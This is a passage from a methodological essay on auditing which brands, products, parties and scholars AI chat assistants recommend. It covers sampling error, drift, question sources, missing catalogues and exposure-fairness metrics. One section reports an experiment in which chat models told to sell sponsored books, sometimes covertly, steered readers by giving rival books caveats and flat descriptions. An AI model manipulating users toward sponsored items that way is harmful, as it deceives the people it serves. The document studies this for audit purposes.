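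Resampling cannot make up for a poor choice of questions. It treats the questions in the audit as a random sample from a larger population, and it works badly when there are very few. Schulte and colleagues used eight questions per sector. The average overlap between repeated answers was below 0.2 for some of their questions and above 0.8 for others, so a different eight could have given a noticeably different result.

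### Drift

The distribution of answers can also change while an auditor is sampling from it, because the company updates the model or the web pages the model searches change. Schulte and colleagues tried to separate this drift from randomness by comparing answers from consecutive days over about 45 days, then collecting up to ten answers to each question within 24 hours. The answers' sources overlapped by 0.34 to 0.42 from one day to the next and by 0.32 to 0.43 within a day, so randomness alone could account for most of the day-to-day change.

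Sielinski reached a similar conclusion by sending the running-gear questions every ten minutes for about four hours, too short a time for many web pages to change. Even so, Runner's World's share of Gemini's citations varied between 5.3% and 7.7%.

However, comparing consecutive days can miss slow drift. If a drill brand's rate fell steadily from 60% to 20% over 45 days, it would fall by less than one percentage point a day, which would barely change the overlap between neighbouring days. An auditor would find the decline by comparing the first week with the last.

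Asking the same questions in both periods gives a more precise estimate of the change. Suppose the auditor puts 80 questions ten times each to an assistant in March and again in June, and ρ is 0.5. For a brand with a rate near 30%, the standard error of the change is about 5.4 points if June's questions are new and about 1.6 points if they are the same as March's, because the differences between questions cancel out. The smaller figure assumes that the brand's rate changes by the same amount on every question, but an update may change which needs lead the assistant to recommend the brand, raising its rate on some questions and lowering it on others.

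Auditors can also try to collect all their answers between model updates. Pu and colleagues collected their main set between 1 and 22 April 2026, after the latest update to GPT-5.3 Instant on 16 March and before OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April. When they returned in August to test the health feature, ChatGPT no longer offered GPT-5.4, one of the two models they had compared. An audit of a consumer product may become impossible to repeat within months. If auditors record the date of every answer, later readers can at least match each result to the model in use at the time.

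If a website limits the number of questions, a large sample takes longer to collect, and the assistant is more likely to be updated in the meantime. If an auditor sends all the questions in one category before those in another, the effect of an update in between will look like a difference between the categories. Shuffling the questions before each pass, as Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues did, spreads that effect across the categories.

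### Where the questions come from

The formulas for sampling error assume that the auditor has the right questions, but nobody outside the companies has a list of what shoppers ask. Researchers have written their own questions, built them from search data or taken them from real conversations.

**Researchers' own templates.** Malthouse and colleagues used the sentence "I am looking for a [category]", followed by formatting instructions. A template makes categories and models easy to compare, and anyone can reuse it. But it gives the assistant no information about the buyer, and such information can determine which brands appear. Craftsman, an established American tool brand, appeared in none of the template's 240 lists for drills. By the usual calculation, the true rate at which it appears in response to this template is very unlikely to exceed 1.3%.

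The researchers then wrote 20 drill requests that described a buyer, such as someone who watches YouTube tutorials and spends weekends building things. Craftsman appeared in 35.4% of the resulting 240 lists. The hiking-jacket brand L.L.Bean went from zero to 5.4% in the same kind of test. Both results for Craftsman can be correct, because they are about different questions. The 35.4% is also less precise than it would be with 240 independent lists, since the lists came from only 20 requests. With a ρ of 0.5, its standard error would be about 8 percentage points instead of 3.

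Templates can also contain the answer. When Malthouse and colleagues added language from the brands' marketing, Craftsman's rate rose to 81.3% and L.L.Bean's to 88.5%. They did this to check that the models knew the brands, and they say ordinary shoppers would be unlikely to write that way. A less careful auditor could produce a similar effect by accident, and a company that wants a flattering figure could do so on purpose.

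Some researchers have a language model write the questions. Sielinski asked ChatGPT for 200 questions on each topic and kept the duplicates, reasoning that a question the model generates often is probably one that people ask often. For multivitamins, 152 of the 200 questions were distinct. But repetition shows what the model tends to write, which may differ from what people ask, and Sielinski acknowledges that the model's associations may have shaped the questions.

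**Questions built from search data.** Monaco and colleagues started with keywords that people in Italy type into search engines and kept commercial ones that named no brand. They sampled these at random across levels of search volume, to include rare searches as well as common ones, and allowed at most two per sub-topic. A language model then turned each keyword into a question, such as which motorbike liability insurance to choose. Others can inspect this population of keywords and sample from it again.

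The sampling method affects what an average means. Suppose ChatGPT recommends a drill brand in 60% of answers to a question asked 9,000 times a month, and in 10% of answers to a question asked 1,000 times a month. The plain average is 35%, but the average weighted by use is 55%. The weighted average is closer to a shopper's chance of seeing the brand, while the plain average is better for judging how the brand does across different needs. Weighting by search volume assumes that people ask assistants and search engines the same questions in the same proportions.

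Search keywords contain little about the person asking. When Monaco and colleagues began the prompt with a short description of a buyer who wanted to spend as little as possible, at least one of the engine's own web searches contained a price word in 86 to 96% of cases in three of the four sectors. Without a description, the figure was 25 to 46%. The assistant may therefore read different pages for a question built from a keyword than for one from a real shopper who mentions a budget.

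Schulte and colleagues took high-volume keywords and used Google's "People Also Ask" box to find related questions. Some of these, such as "What is the 80% rule in running?", don't call for a product. In the property category, only 53.6% of answers mentioned a brand, and the researchers left that category out of their brand analysis. An auditor who counts questions that don't call for a product as shopping questions will get lower recommendation rates for every brand.

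ConsumerQ contains 2,528 requests for buying advice as people typed them, and Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues drew their 117 questions from it. A language model flagged the requests, and human annotators confirmed 89% of the flagged requests that they labelled for the final set. But the researchers had told the model to avoid false alarms even if it missed some genuine requests, and they did not check the messages it did not flag. They therefore cannot say how common such requests are, or whether the missed ones were of a particular kind. Indirect requests, such as a complaint about a broken drill, would be easy to miss.

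The people who wrote the requests also skew towards those interested in technology and wrote mostly in English, so ConsumerQ is likely to contain more questions about graphics cards than a sample of all shoppers would. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues use it as a source of realistic wording and do not claim that it represents consumers. The 117 questions they sent to the assistants are a narrower set, because they left out very specific requests and those tied to a place. This made the answers comparable, but it also removed many of the details that distinguish a conversation from a keyword search.

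People vary greatly in how they ask for the same thing. SparkToro's *Why Everyone Prompts AI Differently (Even When They Want the Same Thing)* describes how eight of the writer's friends, all mothers of children of about the same age, were asked to look for a local basketball league. One told ChatGPT to act as a well-known youth coach and described a seven-year-old who needed nurturing, while another gave only a postcode and an age range.

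The wording of a request may matter less for the leading brands. Fishkin and O'Donnell also asked 142 people to write their own request for headphones for a relative who travels. The requests scored only 0.081 for similarity of meaning, but Bose, Sony, Sennheiser and Apple still appeared in 55 to 77% of the 994 answers. The brands changed when the need changed, for example to gaming or podcasting. An auditor with a limited budget should therefore probably cover more needs before collecting more wordings of each. However, results for four famous headphone brands are weak evidence about smaller ones, and a brand that appears in 5% of answers could appear only when the request contains a particular phrase.

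## Measuring without a catalogue

Repeating a prompt will eventually reveal a brand that an assistant seldom recommends, but not one that it never names. A shop's catalogue would list the missing brand, but an assistant has no catalogue, so auditors have to find or build a substitute.

### The missing denominator

Many recommender metrics divide by the size of the catalogue. Coverage, for instance, is the number of items recommended at least once divided by the number that could have been. Suppose 40 brands of cordless drill are on sale, and an assistant only ever recommends ten of them. Its coverage is 25%. An auditor who compiles the list of brands from the assistant's answers will find only those ten and report 100%.

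Measures of inequality fail in the same way. The Gini coefficient runs from 0, when every brand gets the same number of recommendations, towards 1, when a single brand gets them all. If *m* brands out of *n* share the recommendations equally and the others get none,

*G* = 1 − *m*/*n*.

*G* is 0.75 when calculated over all 40 brands, but 0 over only the ten that appeared. The second calculation makes the market look perfectly equal even though the assistant left out three-quarters of the brands.

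Requiring a minimum number of mentions has a milder version of this effect. Monaco and colleagues included a brand only if at least one engine mentioned it five or more times, which left 1,176 brands. Each engine gave 1,600 answers per sector, so a brand that every engine mentioned four times was excluded. The researchers say their results hold among the brands the engines mention, but the cut-off probably makes the engines appear to mention obscure brands more often than they do. If ten of 100 little-known insurers each appear in 1% of answers and the other 90 never appear, the average rate is 0.1%, but an auditor who sees only the ten will put it at 1%. A market leader that appears in 5% of answers will then seem five times as visible as the average small insurer, when it is actually 50 times as visible.

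### Five places on the list

Malthouse and colleagues compiled their list of competing brands mainly from market research, so that a brand the models left out would be recorded as a zero. They then asked for a cordless drill, a hiking jacket, a coffee maker, cat food and a boat cruise, naming only the category. They sent each request 40 times to each of six models (two each from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic), for 1,200 lists in total.

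Many established brands never appeared. Craftsman and Black+Decker were missing from the drill lists, and L.L.Bean, Eddie Bauer and REI Co-op from the jackets. The models also left out Braun and Philips coffee makers, Freshpet cat food, and the cruise lines Virgin Voyages and Regent Seven Seas. Each category's 240 lists include only 40 from each of the six models, so a model could still recommend a brand about 7% of the time even if the brand is absent from all 40 of its lists.

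The limit of five brands per answer also restricts what these zeros mean. The same five brands filled every drill list, so Craftsman ranked below fifth, but it could have been sixth or fiftieth. The same thing happened with cat food. For cruises, the paper also reports the same five lines in every list but gives Disney Cruise Line a mean reciprocal rank slightly above zero, so some of those perfect scores are presumably rounded.

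On the consumer website, an assistant can name ten or more drills, and a sixth-place brand would often be among them. An auditor could ask for 20 names instead of five and record where each brand first appears in the list. This would separate brands that narrowly miss the top five from those the model hardly ever names.

Web search was also off, so the lists reflect only model memory. With search on, a page about drills for beginners might have brought Craftsman in. Jack and colleagues, who work for a company that advises brands on their visibility in assistants, audited models with search on and found that search did not help many small brands. They sorted 533 brands into five levels of prominence, using sources such as industry rankings and company registers, and checked whether each one appeared in the models' search queries, the search results or the answers. Every brand in the top two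 levels appeared at least once in about 37,000 runs, but 48% of long-tail specialists and 52% of regional companies never did.

### Known but not brought up

A model might omit Craftsman because it learned little about the brand, or because a bare request for a drill does not lead it to the name. Craftsman and L.L.Bean appeared in more than 80% of lists when prompts borrowed the brands' own marketing language, which makes the first explanation hard to defend. Yet L.L.Bean appeared in only 13 of 240 lists for a set of prompts that included a teacher's request for a tough, affordable, practical jacket for school trips. Malthouse and colleagues call such a brand conditionally retrievable, and they caution that a model's ability to name a brand when cued does not prove that its knowledge of the brand is complete or accurate.

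Craftsman's 35.4% in response to descriptions of shoppers' needs is less reliable. The paper describes its method as drawing these descriptions from a general library of 100 shopping scenarios, but its discussion of limitations says they were handwritten for these two brands. If whoever wrote them had Craftsman's typical customer in mind, the figure is higher than a random sample of drill buyers would produce.

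An auditor can also test recognition directly by asking a model what a brand makes. Chu and Hou (2026), in *Incumbent Advantage*, needed invented skincare brands for an experiment, so they showed candidate names to three models and discarded any that triggered specific product knowledge. An auditor can use the same check to confirm that a model knows a real brand. If the model correctly describes the small drill maker's products, lack of recognition does little to explain why it doesn't recommend them.

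Models can also invent convincing details about companies that do not exist, so an auditor should check the details and include some invented names in the test. If a model describes a product range for one invented brand in five, its fluent but vague description of a real brand is weak evidence that it knows the company. Chu and Hou's "awareness probe" asked the model for its top five brands in a category. Despite its name, the probe measures whether the model mentions a brand unprompted, a test Craftsman would have failed.

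The drill maker's options depend on whether the model recognises its brand. A model that does not recognise the brand can recommend it only if the name comes from search, stored information or the question. If the model does recognise it, the auditor should look for the needs and phrases that bring it up, then check how often real shoppers mention them.

### When the outside list is incomplete

A list from outside the model can also leave out brands. For cordless drills, Malthouse and colleagues use market shares from a survey in late 2017 and brand-strength data from September 2022, so neither source would include a company that entered the market in 2023.

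The researchers tried to fill such gaps with brands that the models had recommended in trial runs. This makes sense for recording everything the models recommend, but it distorts the omission rate, the share of listed brands that the models never recommend. If an assistant never recommends eight of the 20 brands on an outside list, its omission rate is 40%. Adding five brands from trial answers, all of them recommended, lowers the rate to 32% although the assistant has not changed. An auditor who records where each brand came from can avoid this problem by calculating omission from the outside list alone.

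*Who Owns the AI Recommendation?* (Żatuchin, 2026) tracked 50 chosen brands in five industries. Its author is affiliated with Rankfor.AI as well as a university. The study put 250 questions to three systems, five times each, and called a question a "vacuum" if every brand on the list appeared in fewer than half of the answers. It found 19 vacuums, which might suggest openings that no brand had yet filled.

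A language model then read the answers without the list. In 18 of the 19 cases, the most frequently named brand was one the study had not tracked. For estate agents' customer-management software, the top brand on the list, HubSpot, appeared in 40% of answers, while Follow Up Boss, which was not on the list, appeared in all of them. Only three of the 19 questions still had no brand that appeared in at least half of the answers. Żatuchin had not yet checked the model's readings by hand, but they seem unlikely to contain enough errors to reverse the result.

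Comparing two independent sources can give a rough estimate of how many items both miss. If one trade directory lists 40 drill brands, another lists 30, and 20 appear in both, a standard estimate of the total is 40 × 30/20 = 60. The two directories together list 50 brands, so they probably miss about ten. The estimate assumes that appearing in one directory does not make a brand more likely to appear in the other. Famous brands tend to appear in both, so the true number of missing brands is usually higher.

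The auditor also has to decide which brands were eligible for each question. Jack and colleagues counted a brand as relevant whenever its industry matched the prompt's, so a French accounting company could count as missing from an answer to a British buyer. They found that regional companies appeared much more often when the prompt mentioned their home region, so part of the gap between large and small brands in their audit comes from the assistant sensibly leaving out companies that do not serve the buyer.

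Their catalogue has another weakness. Where no ranking or register covered a group of brands, a language model drafted the list and people reviewed it. A model is more likely to list small companies it has learned about, so the catalogue may understate how many small companies the assistants omit. When the researchers repeated the analysis on the roughly 320 brands they had selected by hand, the proportions surfacing at each level changed by no more than two percentage points.

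### One brand under several names

Even with a good list, the auditor has to find the listed names in the assistant's prose. An earlier version of Żatuchin's study searched for each brand as a string of letters, ignoring capitals. The search found the consulting company EY in 2,912 answers, because "ey" also occurs in "they", "key" and "journey". Once the software required whole words and capital letters, the count fell to 437, and EY dropped from the most recommended of ten consulting companies to the sixth.

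If an assistant truly names a brand in a share *p* of answers, the extraction software catches a share *s* of those mentions, and it wrongly reports the brand in a share *f* of the other answers, the auditor will measure

*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*.

For a brand that the assistant never names, *p* is zero and the auditor measures *f*. Even if *f* is only 0.5%, an auditor with 800 answers has a 98% chance of at least one false sighting, which would make the excluded brand look merely rare. The auditor can fix this by checking every reported sighting of a rare brand by hand, which takes little work because there are few of them. Missed mentions take more work to find, because the auditor has to read answers in which the software found nothing.

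Not all the accuracy figures that auditors report account for missed mentions. Two language models judged all 300 detections sampled from Żatuchin's revised software to be genuine, and found that it had caught 278 of 282 mentions. The author had yet to check part of the sample. Monaco and colleagues had a language model list the brands in each answer, merged spelling variants and product lines by hand, and found that 96% of the extracted names in 30 answers were correct. That figure does not measure how many names the model missed.

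Deciding which brands an answer recommends is harder than finding their names. Jack and colleagues had two language models do it independently, and the two sets of brands had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.65 to 0.67, about the same as two lists of five that share four names. In the company's earlier work, repeated answers to the same question overlapped by 0.50 to 0.61, so the two models' readings of one answer differed nearly as much as two separate answers. The researchers counted only the recommendations that both models identified, which reduces false positives but undercounts recommendations.

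Technical methods can't always settle whether two names count as the same entity. The four mentions Żatuchin missed were all of AWS, Amazon's cloud business, which raised the question of whether naming AWS counts as naming Amazon. Malthouse and colleagues used a dictionary for each category to map product lines and parent companies to brands, and kept the highest-ranked entry when two names mapped to the same brand. Their drill results would look different if grouped by company, since Stanley Black & Decker owns Craftsman and Black+Decker as well as DeWalt. A competition regulator might count the company as the clear winner, while someone who sells Craftsman tools would still call that brand excluded.

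Counting brands also hides invented products. An assistant could recommend a DeWalt drill with a model number DeWalt has never used, and the answer would count as a normal DeWalt recommendation. Malthouse and colleagues asked for brand names only, so their data cannot contain such errors. An auditor who studies individual products would have to look up each unmatched name, because it might be an invention, a recent launch or a shortened title.

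### Where a full catalogue exists

In a few domains, a complete list of the options already exists. Elections are the clearest case, because the ballot paper names every party. *AP warns* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2025), a press release from the Dutch data protection authority, describes a test of four chatbots before the October 2025 national election. The authority compared them with two established online tools that match voters to parties. According to Euronews (2025), it gave 200 typical voter profiles for each party in parliament to ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Le Chat and asked them for voting advice.

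Two parties, the far-right PVV and the left-wing GroenLinks-PvdA, came first in 56% of cases, and one chatbot put one of them first more than 80% of the time. Because the profiles were spread evenly over the parties, an accurate adviser's first choices should have been roughly even too. The authority could also identify the parties that the chatbots rarely recommended. DutchNews.nl (2025) lists BBB, CDA, SGP and DENK among them, and The Jakarta Post's *Don't ask AI how to vote says Dutch watchdog* (2025) quotes the finding that some parties hardly ever came up even when the profile matched their positions exactly. An audit that compiled its list of parties from the chatbots' answers might have missed them.

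Atkinson and Saproza (2026), in *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, used real voters. They gave Gemini 3 Flash the views of 6,022 Germans who had voted in the 2025 federal election, on taxes, immigration and climate policy, and had it recommend a party to each. For comparison, they scored each of seven parties *j* for each voter with

−Σ *w*ᵢ |*x*ᵢ − *z*ᵢⱼ|,

where *x*ᵢ is the voter's position on issue *i*, *z*ᵢⱼ is the party's position according to a survey of political scientists, and *w*ᵢ is how much the voter cares about the issue. The best match is the party whose score is closest to zero.

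Gemini's recommendation matched this formula's for just under 70% of voters. It recommended the far-right AfD to 29% of them, against 19% under the formula, and the left-wing Die Linke to under 2%, against 5%. Most of the extra AfD recommendations went to people whom the formula matched with other parties on the right. The AfD's prominence may explain this, or Gemini may have rated the mainstream conservatives as more moderate on immigration than the political scientists did. The complete list of parties makes it possible to measure the gap for each one, but the cause is still unknown. The researchers submitted voters in files of 20, so one recommendation may have influenced the next, which would not happen in separate conversations.

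Medical regulators keep registers of licensed doctors. An auditor could use these to check whether the doctors an assistant recommends exist, and to find nearby licensed doctors it never names.

A much larger catalogue exists for published scholars. *Whose Name Comes Up?* (Sánchez-Guzmán, Eberhard and colleagues, 2026) asked 43 language models to recommend professors in six disciplines and compared the names with records of 6.7 million researchers from the academic search engine Semantic Scholar. About a quarter of the recommended names matched no one in those records. The share was 43% for prompts set in South Africa and 16% for prompts set in Japan.

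These estimates of how often the models invent people could be too high or too low. The Semantic Scholar data stop in 2019, so a scholar who first published later would look invented in that source, although the researchers also consulted a 2026 copy of a second index. An invented person with a common name, however, may match a real one by chance when the catalogue has millions of entries. The matching software had a precision and recall of 95.2% against human judgement, but the sample was only 38 recommendations. The precision figure corresponds to 20 correct matches out of 21, which is compatible with a true precision from about 77% to 99%.

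The study also found that asking for a longer list made the answers less accurate. When the prompt asked for ten scholars instead of one, the share of real scholars who worked in the requested field fell by about 42 percentage points, with the other features of the prompt held constant. An auditor who asks for 20 drill brands to find out where Craftsman ranks might similarly get companies that make no drills, and would have to check the lower-ranked names before treating them as recommendations.

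With so many scholars in the catalogue, an auditor learns almost nothing from the absence of any one. The audit sent 928,800 requests for one, five or ten names each. Even if every request had succeeded and no name had repeated, the models would have named fewer than five million people and left out at least 1.7 million. Sánchez-Guzmán and colleagues therefore compared groups, for example by comparing the proportion of women among the recommended scholars with the proportion in the whole catalogue. An auditor of shopping advice could use a register of companies in the same way, comparing small or local firms' share of the recommendations with their share of the firms that sell the product.

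## Exposure fairness when the answer is prose

An auditor can use an outside list of brands to find the ones an assistant never names. The brands it does name can still get very different exposure, because a shopper may read about one in the opening sentence and never reach another in the fourth paragraph. Existing formulas for judging whether a ranked list shares exposure fairly need numbered positions, an estimate of how much attention each position gets, and a measure of what each item deserves. Shopping advice written as prose provides none of these directly.

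### Exposure in a ranked list

Singh and Joachims (2018), in *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings*, give each position *j* in a list a weight *v*ⱼ, the share of users who examine the item there. They also let the system vary its order from one user to the next. If *P*ᵢⱼ is the probability that item *i* appears in position *j*, then

Exposure(*i*) = Σⱼ *P*ᵢⱼ *v*ⱼ.

Their examples use the weights 1/log₂(1 + *j*), a convention from the evaluation of search engines. It gives 1 for first place, 0.63 for second, 0.5 for third and 0.43 for fourth. On one of their definitions, a ranking is fair when exposure is proportional to merit:

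Exposure(A)/Merit(A) = Exposure(B)/Merit(B).

For merit they use relevance, the probability that an item suits someone who sends that query. In their main example, six people apply for a software job. The three men have relevance scores of 0.80, 0.79 and 0.78, and the three women 0.77, 0.76 and 0.75. A system that sorts by score puts every man above every woman, so the men's weights add up to 2.13 and the women's to 1.17. A gap of 0.03 in average relevance has become a gap of 45% in exposure. (Singh and Joachims write 30%, but their weights give 45%, and this agrees with the ratio of 1.75 that they calculate between the men's exposure per unit of relevance and the women's.)

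A simpler rule gives both groups equal average exposure, whatever their merit. In the job example, this lowers a standard score of ranking quality only from 3.819 to 3.803. The rule works badly when merit differs a lot. If three of the six items, all in one group, were almost irrelevant, it would still put them in roughly every second place.

### Taking turns at the top

Suppose drills A and B are equally good and a shop always lists A first. A's exposure is 1 and B's is 0.63. Listing B first would only reverse the unfairness, since two drills can't occupy the same slot. If the shop instead tosses a coin for each shopper, each drill's average exposure is

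½ × 1 + ½ × 0.63 = 0.815.

Biega, Gummadi and Weikum (2018), in *Equity of Attention*, apply this idea to a whole series of rankings. They add up the attention *A*ᵢ that each item has received and the relevance *R*ᵢ it has shown, and measure unfairness as

Σᵢ |*A*ᵢ − *R*ᵢ|.

Suppose each ranking divides one unit of attention and one unit of relevance between two drills, A and B. With A always on top, A gets 0.61 of the attention and B gets 0.39, though each deserves 0.5. After ten shoppers, A has 6.13 units instead of 5 and B has 3.87, so unfairness, the sum of the two gaps, is 2.26. If the drills had alternated, it would be zero. The method of Biega and colleagues reorders each new ranking to reduce the accumulated gap, moving up a drill that has fallen behind, as long as the ranking's quality stays above a set floor.

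Diaz, Mitra and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Stochastic Rankings with Expected Exposure*, look at repeated answers to the same query. Their principle is that items of equal relevance should receive equal exposure on average. They compare each item's average exposure ε with a target ε*, the exposure it would have if the system drew at random from all the ideal rankings, and they measure the gap as a squared distance:

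‖ε − ε*‖² = ‖ε‖² − 2 ε·ε* + ‖ε*‖².

For the two drills in a fixed order, ε is (1, 0.63), ε* is (0.815, 0.815) and the distance is 0.068. The term ‖ε‖² measures disparity and grows as exposure concentrates on a few items. The term ε·ε* measures how much of the exposure goes to relevant items. A system that shuffled its whole catalogue for every query would have the lowest possible disparity but give useless results, so auditors have to read the two terms together.

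Biega and colleagues add up the attention an item receives across queries. Diaz and colleagues object that a system could then make up for an item's lack of attention by showing it to people who need something else, so they measure exposure separately for each need. This disagreement matters more for assistants than for shops, because people tell assistants much more about what they need.

### Randomness that nobody tuned

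A fair ranker orders items at random, with probabilities chosen to match their merit. An assistant's answers also vary between sessions, but their probabilities come from its training text, the pages it has just read and its hidden instructions, and nobody sets them so that equally good drills get equal exposure.

If an assistant names drill A first in 80% of answers and drill B first in the other 20%, A's average exposure is 0.93 and B's is 0.70, so exposure is unequal even though the answers vary. An auditor can find this split by rerunning the question, but the amount of variation alone is weak evidence of fairness. ChatGPT's product lists changed more between repeats than Gemini's, but that does not make ChatGPT fairer.

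Singh and Joachims also suggest tying the random draw to the user's identity, so that someone who repeats a query gets the same list while sellers still share exposure across users. An assistant that makes a new draw in every session can give the same shopper different recommendations for the same query.

### How people read a chat answer

The position weights are supposed to describe how real readers distribute their attention. *Policy Learning for Fairness in Ranking* (2019) lists three ways to estimate them in a working system. Researchers can track users' eyes, swap two results for some users and compare the clicks, or find cases in past logs where the system happened to show the same item in different positions. Nobody has published comparable weights for shopping advice in a chat assistant. Only the company that runs the assistant could swap results or read the logs, and clicks may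 be too rare to help much.

Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, found that users rarely clicked on the sources cited in Google's AI Overviews. They analysed a month of browsing by 900 American adults in March 2025, in which about 18% of searches produced an Overview. Users clicked on a cited source in about 1% of visits to pages with an Overview. They clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of visits to those pages, against 15% for pages without an Overview, and ended their browsing session more often after seeing a page with one (26% against 16%). The differences remained after the researchers controlled for the length and form of the query, though an observational study can't establish that the Overview caused them.

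If a source attracts clicks in 1% of visits when it comes first and in 0.63% when it comes second, a researcher would need more than 9,000 visits with each order to detect the difference reliably. Even then, the result would describe only people who click. It would miss the attention of a shopper who reads "buy the Makita" and goes to a local shop.

Eye-tracking can detect readers who look at an answer without clicking. *AI Overviews in Academic Search* (2026) describes an experiment by Rolon-Merette and colleagues in which AI Overviews drew more visual attention than standard results but did not change click-through rates. The browsing data showed lower click rates, and the different settings may explain the conflict. An auditor who used clicks to measure attention would have missed the extra visual attention in the experiment.

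Reading order may also affect people's opinions. In *First Impressions* (2026), participants rated products from a description, then saw an AI summary and users' reviews in one order or the other, and rated the products again after each. This design tests whether a summary has more influence before the reviews or after them, but it compares whole blocks of text, so it cannot supply weights for the individual products within a block.

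The most direct evidence on choice comes from two experiments in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026). In these experiments, 2,012 frequent e-book readers each chose one book from a catalogue of 5,495, using either a search page or a chat assistant running on one of five leading models. The researchers designated a random fifth of the books as sponsored without telling the participants, so readers who weren't steered would choose a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

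| How the system promoted the sponsored books | Participants who chose one |
|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books at the top | 22.4% |
| Chat, sponsored book first in a row of suggestions, neutral descriptions | 26.8% |
| Chat, model told to persuade | 61.2% |
| Chat, model told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Chat, model told to persuade without showing it | 40.7% |

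Position had little effect. The assistant's search tool returned five books at a time. If choices followed the logarithmic weights, the first book would get 34% of them, which is above the confidence interval for the neutral chat (22.5 to 31.2%). In the neutral chat, a sponsored book was roughly one and a half times as likely to be chosen as each of the other four. When the model argued for the sponsored book, it was about six times as likely.

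The persuading models wrote on average 67 more words about a sponsored book than about the others. They gave the other books caveats and warnings more often (by 55 percentage points) and flat, perfunctory descriptions more often (by 42 points). These two habits were the strongest predictors of readers choosing a sponsored book, ahead of tailoring the pitch to the reader. Superlatives did not predict choices, possibly because the models used them for nearly every sponsored book, leaving too little variation to measure an effect. The models chose their own tactics in each conversation, so these are associations and may partly reflect which readers were easier to persuade.

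Salvi and colleagues told the models to sell, and they tested only one cheap kind of product in a single session. An ordinary assistant may use milder language. The sixfold advantage is therefore an extreme case, and auditors shouldn't use it as a weight. But the experiment shows that an item's exposure in prose can depend on what the answer says about its rivals, and position weights don't account for this.

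Diaz and colleagues offer a second model of reading that fits prose better. Readers may stop once an item satisfies them, so the attention left for later items depends on the earlier ones. Suppose that 20% of readers stop after a plain mention of a drill and 70% stop after "this is the one I'd buy". The next drill in the answer then has an exposure of 0.8 after the plain mention and 0.3 after the endorsement, though it comes second in both cases. Measuring the real percentages would take an experiment that varies the wording and keeps the products and their order the same.

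The problem predates today's assistants. *Tidying Up the Conversational Recommender Systems' Biases* (2023), a survey of systems that recommend through dialogue, treated position bias and framing as intertwined and noted that a well-worded explanation might make up for a low position in the list.

### Mentioned, cited or picked

Without an attention curve, auditors usually count appearances, and the result depends on what they count. Suppose an auditor asks an assistant ten times which drill to buy. The assistant names brands A and B in all ten answers but picks A in eight and B in two. Exposure is 1:1 by mention and 4:1 by pick. It is also 1:1 by position if each brand is named first in five answers, which is possible because an assistant doesn't always name its pick first.

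An auditor could combine the measures by giving a mention a weight of 1 and a pick an extra weight *w*. The ratio of A's exposure to B's is then

(10 + 8*w*)/(10 + 2*w*).

The exposure ratio is 1.5 when *w* is 1 and 2.5 when *w* is 5, and it approaches 4 as *w* grows. A pick with *w* = 5 is worth six plain mentions, close to the advantage that active persuasion gave the sponsored books. Until someone measures *w* for ordinary shopping answers, auditors can honestly report only a range, here from 1:1 to 4:1. The choice of weight hardly matters if the range is narrow, but if a regulator's conclusion would change within it, the auditor needs a user study before going further.

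Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found a first-person preference, such as "my pick would be", in 79% of the ChatGPT answers that recommended a product, compared with 7% for Gemini and 2% for AI Overviews. An auditor who defined a pick by first-person wording would have plenty of data on ChatGPT and almost none on the other two. The assistants differ less in how often they call something "the best", but that isn't the same as picking one product, since an assistant can call several products the best at something.

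Most answers did not have a single winner. ChatGPT arranged its products by category in 71% of answers, Gemini in 65% and AI Overviews in 44%. Such an answer might name one drill as the best for concrete, another for light work and a third for a small budget. The third drill comes last in the text but is the top recommendation for readers on a small budget. Giving it a position weight of 0.5 would understate its exposure to those readers and overstate it to the rest.

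Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues coded each answer as a whole, recording whether it gave a main recommendation with alternatives, one option per category, or an unranked list. They also noted whether it labelled anything the best and whether it stated a preference. To calculate exposure, an auditor would need a similar code for every item. Salvi and colleagues coded individual items, checking each book's description for eleven tactics of promotion and disparagement. A coder could combine the two approaches by recording whether each product is the main pick, the winner of a category, an alternative, a plain mention or a product to avoid, and how many words and caveats it gets.

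Such codes keep information that a rank discards, but coders make mistakes when assigning them. The two language models that Jack and colleagues used often disagreed even on which brands an answer recommended, and finer categories would probably lower agreement. The roles also change from one answer to the next. For 26 to 37% of questions, depending on the assistant, three repeated answers differed in whether they grouped the products by category.

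Other researchers avoid the problem by telling the model to produce a list. Minici and colleagues instructed three models to return the ten latest news articles on a topic as bullet points with links, and nothing else. This made it easy to compare the models with Google News using established measures. GPT-4o mini linked to about 11 different outlets per topic over a week, against about 20 for Google News. The paper calls the spread of links across outlets a distribution of attention, but the researchers counted every link equally and did not observe any readers. Few users would ask for a list like this, or for the five-name lists that Malthouse and colleagues requested.

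Audits should count citations separately from mentions. Monaco and colleagues define a brand's mention rate as the share of answers that name it and its citation rate as the share that list its official website as a source. They divide each rate by its average for the same assistant and commercial sector before comparing the two, because citations are less common than mentions. They could calculate citation rates only for the 683 of their 1,176 brands whose official site they knew. In 36.2% of the mentions they checked, the brand's name appeared only on other organisations' pages. A drill maker can therefore be prominent in the answers while its website gets no exposure, and a magazine that reviews drills can be cited often even though it doesn't sell them.

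The interface also affects how visible a citation is. AI Overviews place links both in the text, which held 4.9 websites on average, and in a side panel, which held 5.8. Chapekis and colleagues note that on a phone, the sources may not appear until the user taps to see more. Gemini attaches its links to particular passages, which covered a median of 39% of the text in the answers that Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues collected. A citation rate counts all of these links equally, though a source linked to the sentence that names the winning drill is probably worth more than one linked to a remark about battery care.

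### Merit depends on what the user said

Fair exposure also needs a measure of each item's merit. In the framework of Singh and Joachims, an item's relevance is the share of people sending a query who would find it relevant. Suppose 60% of people who ask for a cordless drill want a light drill for putting up shelves and 40% want a hammer drill for concrete. The light drill then has a merit of 0.6 and the hammer drill 0.4, so fair exposure is in the ratio 3:2. Once a shopper mentions concrete walls, the light drill's merit for that shopper falls to zero, and an assistant that still gave it 60% of the exposure would be giving bad advice.

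An auditor must assess merit separately for each stated need, using the same context the assistant had. If a user mentioned concrete in an earlier chat, that may change which drills merit exposure, even if the question doesn't mention it. Many requests are also too vague to determine merit. ChatGPT asked the user to narrow down the request in 82% of its product answers, Gemini in 94% and AI Overviews in 97%. For a vague request, an answer with one drill per category may be both the fairest and the most useful.

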